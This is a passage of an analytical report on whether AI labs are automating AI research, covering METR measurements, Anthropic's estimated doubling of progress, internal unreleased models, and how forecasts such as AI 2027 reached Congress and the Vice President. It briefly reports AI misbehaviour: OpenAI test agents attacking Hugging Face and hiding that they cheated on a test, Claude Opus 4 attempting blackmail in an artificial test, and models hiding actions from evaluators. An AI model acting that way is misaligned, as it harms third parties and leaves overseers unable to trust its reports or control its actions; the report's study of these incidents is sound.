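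## What has been observed inside AI companies since

By December 2026, enough evidence existed to check whether labs were automating AI research, whether this was speeding up progress, whether labs were using their strongest systems before anyone else could, and whether outsiders were learning of these developments late. Some of the evidence comes from company statements and staff surveys, some from published test scores, and a little from outsiders who worked inside a lab. It shows how fast models have improved much more clearly than it shows why.

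### How much of the research job AI can do

METR's tests of public models provide the best outside measurement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the best public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

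METR can check the answers to the 27-hour tasks, and AI does best on work that can be checked. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's figures imply if the results are especially easy to check. When tasks are picked at random from a lab's own work, models can only handle shorter ones than METR's figures imply. So a lab can't assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon will complete three days of a researcher's ordinary work.

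Choosing experiments matters more to the forecasts than writing code. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to isolate this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. On each task, a model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts and compared the model with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

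Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on automated researchers getting ten times as much out of the same chips. At the pace reported in *TasteVal*, models would go from 2.3 times to ten times in a little over six months. Eight tasks are a small basis for that projection, though, and they don't cover deciding which research projects to start, which a lab also has to do.

Models look weaker at judging projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for agreement among humans. The test can't show who was right when a model and the researchers disagreed, because it scores agreement rather than results.

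According to the companies, AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Anthropic has published a graph of how much of its research and development it has automated, and to what degree. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated that graph and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Their projection depends on how Anthropic classifies its own tasks, which outsiders can't check. In May, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, was more cautious in *Automating AI Research* (2026). He didn't expect a model to train its own successor from start to finish that year, but thought it could happen within a year or two, most likely with a small model first.

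### Faster coding and faster research

Faster coding speeds up research only as much as the rest of the job allows. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied this point to Anthropic's account of its work in the second quarter of 2026. If half the job is not coding and that half is a strict bottleneck, useful code output can at most double, so any larger rise must include code that contributes little. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's model, but the amount of code AI writes is clearly a poor measure of research speed.

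Controlled trials have become harder to run. METR's first trial found that early-2025 AI tools made experienced open-source developers slower. In a February update, METR (2026) called the data from its second trial unreliable. More developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably lost many of those AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

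Surveys give larger numbers. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how badly people had judged their own speed in earlier research. At Anthropic, the median researcher reported a doubling of productivity with Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and the average was fourfold with Mythos, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

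Outsiders didn't believe the fourfold figure. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, well-informed Anthropic employees think the figure is closer to 1.5 times. Todd cites an estimate of 1.6 times by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt and adds that the survey favoured people who used AI the most.

*AI 2027* forecast an AI R&D progress multiplier of 1.5 for early 2026. Comparing this with the surveys requires converting faster work into faster research. A common simplification gives labour and computing power for experiments equal weight, so research speeds up by the square root of the speedup in labour. Greenblatt's 1.6 then becomes a multiplier of about 1.3, and the Anthropic survey's 4 becomes 2. A multiplier of 1.5 would require staff to work 2.25 times as fast.

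The scenario was therefore probably a little too optimistic about early 2026, unless Anthropic's staff were much better judges than the outsiders. Lifland and Kokotajlo came to the same conclusion in February. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the year.

### Anthropic at twice its old pace

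The evidence for a large speed-up became much stronger in November, when METR published the results of an eleven-week study at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

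METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration came from bad measurements at the start.

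The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the speed. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence.

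Progress has sped up before without automated research. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Around that time, labs introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the new acceleration comes on top of the earlier one. But the earlier acceleration shows that a better training method can have an effect of this size.

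OpenAI's data point the same way. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model useful. It also can't show whether AI or people found the improvements.

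METR's factor of two covers all progress, while the multipliers in *AI 2027* cover only algorithms. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The table shows a rough version of the same conversion for METR's central estimate and for the low and high figures that METR said wouldn't surprise it. The conversion assumes that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, that algorithms and computing power contribute equally to progress, and that computing power grows at its usual rate.

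| Overall pace | Speed-up due to AI | Implied multiplier for algorithms | When *AI 2027* reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Early 2026 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | About January 2027 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.8 | About March 2027 |

Under this conversion, METR's central estimate puts Anthropic about two months ahead of the scenario in November 2026, compared with the five months that Lifland and colleagues calculated. The low estimate puts it most of a year behind, so the five-month lead is too uncertain for officials to treat as a measurement.

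Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises her estimate to about ten times.

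Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold gain. The match is close, but it depends on METR's central estimate. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same steps imply that algorithmic progress is 1.8 times as fast and labour a little over three times as fast, before allowing for discoveries becoming harder. The staff would then be overestimating by a large factor, as Redwood and Todd thought they were in the spring.

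The central estimate was higher than even the forecasters had expected. In August, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues took METR's report as evidence that their model was wrong, though they couldn't settle on how. Such a surprising number is also a reason to suspect the measurement. Deciding between these explanations probably depends on the redacted evidence, which METR considered more informative than the index.

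### Models the public has not used

Anthropic's published scores now include some models that customers can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that these scores rule out an interpretation that the public models alone allowed, in which progress was steady apart from a single jump with Mythos. Still, an Anthropic system card had already put the acceleration at about 1.7, and the newest internal models raised the estimate only to 1.9, so outsiders could have seen most of the acceleration without those models' scores.

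On October 6, 2026, OpenAI revealed an unreleased internal model by posting 722 mathematics manuscripts that the model had written, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The company withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project, which works on computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45 percent of the papers included proof code that a computer could check.

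The proofs are unusually good evidence about a private system, because anyone can check them without running the model that wrote them. They establish that OpenAI had a model with these abilities before the public could use it. Measuring how far ahead that model was would require giving the best public model the same 4,000 problems and as much computing power for each one.

Computing power may explain much of the difference. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who suggests that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The figure is imprecise, but computing power matters to how the internal–public gap is defined, because a company could release its best model the day it finished training and still get results from it that no customer could afford.

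Competition seems to have kept the time gap fairly short. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. By early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged the real lead to be zero to two months. A company with such a small lead loses customers if it holds back a good model for long. Claude Mythos Preview shows that danger can outweigh this pressure, and in November Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

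The labs use their strongest systems internally first. Outsiders can date the start of internal use when a company discloses it, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, and they can compare models on any test whose scores the company publishes. They can't tell whether a lab has a better model that it hasn't disclosed. METR had more access than any other outsider whose findings are public, but Lorica notes that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

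### What the public learned, and when

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, but it was less certain in the version it showed METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

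The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, almost four months later.

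Anthropic was by then preparing to sell shares, and it said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

An earlier exchange also shows the value of outside review. In February, Anthropic published its assessment of the risks from automated research. In May, METR (2026) replied that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR said the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. By November, METR thought this had happened.

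The public has therefore learned the conclusions within months, while most of the evidence has stayed private. That is better than in *AI 2027*, where Congress learns about Agent-4 from a leaked memo, because Anthropic invited the evaluators in and let them publish an unwelcome judgment. According to a note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose when Anthropic did so and whether its own findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers.

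This arrangement depends on the company's consent, and no comparable investigation of another lab's research speed has been published. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A subpoena would at least let legislators see the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

### Dated predictions against the record

The *AI 2027* team has raised its estimate of how fast events are moving relative to its scenario. Its first overall figure was 65 percent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo reached it by averaging categories of predictions, because seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power and they didn't want those to dominate. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70 to 90 percent.

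An outside check from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more generous and found reality "roughly one month behind the scenario". Six months after publication, that would mean progress at about 83 percent of the scenario's pace. The table includes some of the predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded, along with later ones and several from Aschenbrenner. SWE-bench Verified tests how well AI systems fix real software bugs.

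| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5 percent | Too high |
| *AI 2027*: $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company in 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI | Slightly low |
| *AI 2027*: a $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | OpenAI had it by October | Up to four months early |
| *AI 2027*: algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 | About 1.3, on Greenblatt's estimate | Probably a little high |
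| *AI 2027*: a public model trained with 10^27 operations in late 2025 | Most Claude models of 2026 used under 10^26 | Too high for most Claude models |
| *AI 2027* timelines model: three working weeks at 80 percent success by the end of 2026 | Public models reach 27 hours at 50 percent | Too high for public models |
| Aschenbrenner: open models fall a couple of years behind | The best are some months behind | Wrong so far |
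| Aschenbrenner: key secrets leak to China by mid-2026 | No public evidence settles it | Unknown |
| Aschenbrenner: a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | The leading labs remain private companies | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner: a 100-gigawatt computing cluster by 2030 | Far beyond current projections | Not yet due, unlikely |

The computing forecast missed by the widest margin. Kaplan's statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the totals include training after pretraining. A commenter pointed out that because the statement covers only "most" models, Mythos and Fable may have used more computing. Other companies' models may have too, so the statement doesn't rule out a public model trained with 10^27 operations.

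Still, a lab evidently reached the frontier with less than a tenth of the computing power used by the scenario's public model. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. This fits the forecasters' emphasis on algorithms, but it makes computing power a worse guide to what a lab has built. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Those estimates were for models that outsiders could use, and outsiders have even less information about internal ones.

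Aschenbrenner's electricity forecast looks too high. He expected the largest single cluster to need about 100 gigawatts by 2030. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reported the International Energy Agency's projection that all the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours that year, an average of about 114 gigawatts. His one cluster would therefore need nearly as much power as the agency expects all data centres to use.

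Other forecasters mostly erred in the opposite direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated its pace the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that events the leaders expected within six months took six to eighteen months. An official who discounted the *AI 2027* team for coming from the AI world and relied on superforecasters instead would have been less prepared for 2026.

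## How the writings reached officials

Vice President JD Vance has said that he read one of these forecasts. His statement is the strongest evidence that the writings reached officials, because it comes from an official who read one. Hearing transcripts are nearly as useful, since anyone can search them for a title or an argument. Press reports that unnamed officials passed an essay around are harder to check, and praise from people who hold no office is the weakest evidence.

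### The Vice President and "the paper"

On his podcast, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Kokotajlo how fast AI was really moving (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). Six days later, on May 21, the same podcast released an interview with Vance (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). Near the end, Vance said he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on" but hadn't listened to the episode.

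Vance gave no title, but "the paper" was almost certainly *AI 2027*, since Kokotajlo had been the podcast's previous guest. Axios' *First look* stated in July 2026 that Vance had read the scenario, perhaps based on this interview. It is unclear from his remark whether he read all of it or skimmed the summary.

Vance did not seem to share its view of how fast things would move. When Douthat asked how likely an AI-driven economic revolution was while Trump and Vance were in office, Vance gave the example of bank tellers. People in the 1970s expected cash machines to replace tellers, but he said there are now more of them than before. He thought truck drivers would get more sleep and better pay rather than lose their jobs. When Douthat suggested that this was a prediction of fairly slow change, Vance agreed.

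He worried mostly that teenagers would come to prefer chatbots to each other, and that people might "wake up very soon" in a world without cybersecurity, where no bank account was safe. He did not mention AI doing AI research, the central event of *AI 2027*.

Douthat then asked whether the American government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He said that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He also talked about Pope Leo XIV, whom he had just met in Rome, and said the church was equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI in a way the American government was not.

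People who follow AI policy disagree about what this exchange shows about *AI 2027*. Critics think the scenario backfired, because Vance read a warning about losing control of AI but remembered the race with China instead. Much of the plot concerns a race against a Chinese company that steals an American model, and only an American company ever builds a superintelligence that obeys people, so a reader could easily conclude that making AI safe and beating China are the same task.

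The scenario's defenders reply that Washington had viewed new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so they consider it remarkable that a vice president who had read the scenario treated a pause as an open question.

Both sides probably credit the scenario with too much influence. Douthat raised both the pause and the arms race before Vance answered, and anyone in Vance's position might have wondered about China without having read Kokotajlo. Vance also disliked regulation before the scenario appeared. At a Paris summit in February, two months before *AI 2027* was published, he warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Fortune, 2025).

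"I don't know" is still a more open answer than that speech would suggest, which slightly strengthens the defenders' case. But *AI 2027* contains a possible reply to Vance's question, and he didn't use it. In the ending where the committee slows down, the United States can do so partly because the President has moved most of the other leading American companies' computing power to OpenBrain. Vance may have found that implausible, forgotten it, or not read that far.

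By September 2026 Vance sounded warier of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported his unease about some uses of the technology and about people treating it as a person. This unease continued the worry about chatbots he had described in Rome. It had little to do with automated research, so it is not evidence of a delayed effect of *AI 2027*.

### A red line in the House

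On June 25, five weeks after the Vance interview, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Nobody in the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), names *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* or anyone who wrote them. The transcript does not include the witnesses' written statements.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said he understood that AI systems would soon be able to conduct their own research and development. He asked how the United States could "best harness" this ability while keeping it from China. Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that American intelligence agencies urgently needed to find out whether Chinese systems could do such work. He also warned that nobody would want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its own successor. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in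 an artificial test.

Moran then asked what red line the Chinese must not cross. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked for the advocacy group AI Policy Network, gave an answer that applied to any country. Once a system at the level of AGI could build itself and its successors, he said, "that is the very clear red line in which the danger starts". He wanted the government involved in testing by that point. Moran fully agreed and added that the United States had to win the race.

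Beall and Moran agreed on the line but apparently disagreed about what it meant. Beall saw it as the point where people might lose control of AI, while Moran compared it to the days when America established itself as a superpower. A legislator can therefore understand a forecast of automated research correctly and still come away more eager to go faster.

The table compares the hearing with the five claims that Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team have in common.

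| Shared claim | What members and witnesses said |
|---|---|
| AI research is automated early | Moran expected it soon, and Beall and Clark treated it as a serious danger |
| This greatly speeds AI progress | Nobody made the argument |
| Companies use their strongest systems internally first | Nobody raised it |
| The public and most of government learn late | Clark said Americans would hear about dangerous behaviour in American models |
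| Rivalry and theft push everyone to hurry | Most members said so |

The answers on secrecy matter most for policy. Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry that an AI model might turn on him. Clark said he shouldn't, because American companies research such behaviour and publish what they find. He said Congress would hear about a problem in an American model but not in a Chinese one, though he added that companies needed to keep publishing. In *AI 2027*, an American company stops publishing, and Congress learns of the danger from a newspaper.

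Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said that AGI should not be released until "we know it is safe". Such a rule would let OpenBrain, the fictional company in "AI 2027", use Agent-4 internally for as long as it liked, provided it never released the model. The members had picked up the idea that AI might soon build AI, but not the forecasters' reason for examining what companies do with their models before release.

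At the hearing, Clark described powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Beall later repeated it, crediting Clark. The essay reached the committee because Clark, Amodei's colleague, was testifying. No comparable phrase links the hearing to *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*.

Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, comes closest to Aschenbrenner. He wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", and predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would be the superpower of the century. Clark answered that the comparison was partly wrong, since private companies had built frontier AI. The comparison is obvious, and a commission that advises Congress had recommended a similar project the previous November, so Torres could easily have drawn it from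 a source other than *Situational Awareness*.

Congress had also heard about a sudden supply of automated programmers nine days before *AI 2027* came out. On March 25, 2025, Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, testified to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), he asked what the government would do if a leading company announced that its forthcoming model could do the work of a million of the best programmers. The idea is close to a superhuman coder. The main difference is that Mitre's company announces its model, whereas OpenBrain keeps quiet.

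### Kokotajlo before the Senate

On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo spoke to senators himself. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had called the hearing because of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. That July, OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking skills. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that about 1,200 of the agents joined a shared message board and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Painter said they also spent days trying to hide that they had been cheating on the test.

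Kokotajlo used the incident to explain automated research. He said that about a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that companies that automated their research would have groups hundreds of times larger. People at such a company now resemble managers with AI employees, he said, but would later be more like a board of directors, relying on explanations written by the AIs they were supposed to oversee. He expected AIs with the wrong goals to become harder to notice, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and are getting better at hiding what they have done.

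He recommended far more transparency and gave an example from the same incident. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several cases of misbehaving agents, with six days on its premises. He also recommended moving computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their computing power for AI research and development. He argued that cutting that share to 10 percent would slow research considerably and leave the companies more chips for customers and safety work.

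According to Liu, Kokotajlo's account of AIs building AIs led the senators to argue about China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Vance had expressed the same doubt sixteen months earlier, but Kokotajlo's opening statement had proposed changing how companies use their chips rather than a pause. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, challenged the assumption behind Ernst's remark, finding it hard to believe that a government which tightly restricts the internet would let AI agents operate uncontrolled in its own economy.

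Hawley was more interested in making companies pay for damage. A commenter on Kokotajlo's published statement, who watched the whole hearing, recalls Kokotajlo agreeing that liability was necessary but insufficient, because companies would still have a strong financial reason to be first and penalties would come long after the harm.

Hawley had decided to pursue liability before Kokotajlo spoke. He announced his plans for a bill the day before the hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Earlier that month he had opened an investigation of OpenAI, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes his letter to Altman. The letter cites OpenAI's report on the break-in, which Hawley complained was heavily redacted, and three Anthropic researchers who had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

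The senators also heard about automated research from other witnesses, including Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research. He told them that labs could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. His post about the hearing, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), cites Anthropic's figure that Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February.

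Hobbhahn's advice addressed the problem of internal models more directly than anything members had said at the House hearing. Roll Call reports that he wanted Congress to require evaluators to work inside companies during development and internal use. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim of New Jersey, worried that many incidents never became public. Both points fit *AI 2027* well, but the Hugging Face case was a simpler reason to make them, because OpenAI's agents had done their damage during a test, before any question of selling them arose.

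The invitation is good evidence that Hawley's staff thought Kokotajlo was worth hearing, and his testimony put the forecast in the Senate's official record. The testimony can't have prompted the investigation or the plan for a liability bill, because both came before it.

### Aschenbrenner's readers and his fund

The evidence that officials read *Situational Awareness* is less direct. A Fortune profile says that Aschenbrenner has held private discussions with policymakers, and claims that policymakers and national security officials eagerly circulated the essay, but it names none of them. The magazine spoke to more than a dozen people, mostly friends, former colleagues, investors and Silicon Valley insiders, who were better placed to know how the essay had spread among investors than in government.

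Ivanka Trump praised the essay on social media in September 2024, when her father was running for president and she held no office. Her praise made people around the campaign more likely to hear of it, but nobody has shown that Donald Trump read the essay or that it changed anything he did.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Fortune that his first reaction was "Oh man, another one". After reading the essay, he thought that "some general or national security person" would read it too and decide to act. This was a good guess about the intended audience. Fortune compares Aschenbrenner's ambition to that of George Kennan, the diplomat whose 1946 telegram helped persuade Washington that the Soviet Union was a threat. Kennan was writing to his superiors in the State Department, and historians can look up their replies, whereas Aschenbrenner's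 conversations were private.

A specialist in AI governance told the magazine that the essay's ideas were already "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and that Aschenbrenner had packaged them well. An official who met lab staff regularly could have absorbed the same argument without reading the essay. Good packaging can still matter to someone with limited time and no contacts at the labs.

Aschenbrenner also profits if people believe him. His fund buys shares in companies that make chips, build computing infrastructure and generate power. It gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of 2025, and a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth in it. *Situational Awareness* predicts that Congress will spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and largely recommends that it do so. If officials took that advice, many of the fund's investments would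 probably rise in value even if AGI never arrived.

Government decisions can affect the fund, as its Intel investment shows. In early 2025 the fund disclosed options to buy Intel shares worth about $459 million. The share price climbed that summer after the federal government invested in the company, and Nvidia then bought a $5 billion stake. Nothing in Fortune's account suggests that Aschenbrenner had any part in the government's decision. But officials who take his advice on chips or electricity should know that he invests in both.

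His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, sees the fund as a way to earn credibility by betting his own money. That is a fair defence of his sincerity, but the conflict of interest remains because even a sincere investor gains when the government buys what he owns.

### Interviews, exercises and campaigns

The *AI 2027* team looked for an audience in Washington, though it had no fund to promote. In 2025, the national security law publication Lawfare interviewed Kokotajlo and Lifland. Lawfare was a sensible choice because many of its readers work in government or advise it, but an interview leaves no record of which officials listened. Vance read *AI 2027* itself and did not listen to Douthat's podcast. Another route was through Dean Ball, a policy analyst who wrote a transparency proposal with Kokotajlo in 2024 and joined the White House staff the following spring.

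Tabletop exercises could have a stronger effect than an interview. A person who plays the President has to decide what to do about a company that has told almost nobody about its best system, and may remember that difficulty better than an argument. *AI 2027* doesn't name the participants in its exercises. The exercises took place before publication, so any official who took part may have shaped the scenario as well as learned from it.

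Advocacy groups used *AI 2027* to support their own proposals. One was the Center for AI Policy, which Larsen had founded before he co-wrote the scenario. In April 2024, a year before the scenario came out, the Center published a model bill that would have required permits for the most dangerous systems. The scenario later gave the Center's lobbyists a vivid story to tell in congressional offices. It is hardly independent support for the Center's proposals, because Larsen founded the Center and co-wrote the scenario.

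In July 2026 the AI Futures Project went beyond forecasting and published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that the right policy was worth recommending even to people who would probably ignore it.

### An adviser who thought the story had failed

Two days after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued on X that the pessimists had been wrong to expect a rapid takeoff. They had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become superintelligent. Instead, he wrote, the best models had similar scores, and the companies kept overtaking one another.

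Sacks was right about the competition. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves later judged the leading company's advantage to be smaller than the one *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain. But *AI 2027* doesn't have AI take over the research until 2027, so a close race in August 2025 was only slight evidence against it. Sacks was also comparing public models, which reveal little about what each company is running internally. If companies release a model whenever a rival catches up, as OpenBrain does, one would expect their products to be similar.

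Fifteen months after the post, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This makes Sacks's verdict look premature, though it doesn't prove that a takeoff has begun.

Sacks's post described the argument well enough to show that he knew it, though he disagreed with it. He didn't name *AI 2027*, so he may have been thinking of older versions of the same idea, including I. J. Good's. Aaronson had told Fortune that Aschenbrenner's case for beating China reached Washington just as people who favoured faster AI development, including Sacks, were gaining influence. Aaronson feared that such people would use the essay whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. Sacks could accept the case for beating China without believing in the intelligence explosion, which was Aschenbrenner's main reason for thinking the race so urgent.

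### Readers nobody hears about

The known readers are an unrepresentative sample. Vance's reading is known because a columnist happened to interview him a few days after interviewing Kokotajlo, and Sacks's because he posts his opinions. Most of the people who draft bills and write briefing papers neither give interviews nor post their opinions. If a committee lawyer read *AI 2027* and later added "internal use" to a definition, that would have affected the law more than a vice president reading it and carrying on as before, but the press would probably never report it.

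The lack of a citation in a transcript is also hard to interpret. Moran introduced automated research with the words "It is my understanding", and that understanding could have come from a staff memo, a conversation with Beall, a news story or *AI 2027*. An official persuaded by the scenario might still prefer not to cite it, since one version ends with the death of almost everyone. It is easier to quote a company executive or a RAND witness making a similar point.

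Even when a reader's views are well documented, comparing them before and after rarely isolates the effect of what they read. Vance's views are on record in February 2025, May 2025 and September 2026. Between the last two dates, the models became far more capable, AI agents broke into real companies, and Vance had many unpublished conversations about AI. If he had publicly supported a pause, *AI 2027* would have been only one of several plausible reasons.

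Hawley's letter to Altman is more informative than any of this because it names the OpenAI report and the researchers he relied on. He quoted the researchers to support his investigation, but the report had already given him reason to open one. He might well have sent the same letter without the researchers.

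## What policy research took from them

The forecasts' influence is easier to trace in policy papers than in what officials read, because papers have dates and reference lists. A paper's date rules out borrowing from scenarios that came out later, and its footnotes show what the writer used a forecast for. The first relevant paper is a proposal that one of the *AI 2027* authors wrote before that scenario came out.

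### Two arguments older than the scenario

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo set out a plan for openness six months before the scenario. California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, an AI regulation bill, and they disagreed about its merits. Both were unsure how far AI would go, and they listed forecasts ranging from another tool like the word processor to a new species smarter than people, without choosing between them.

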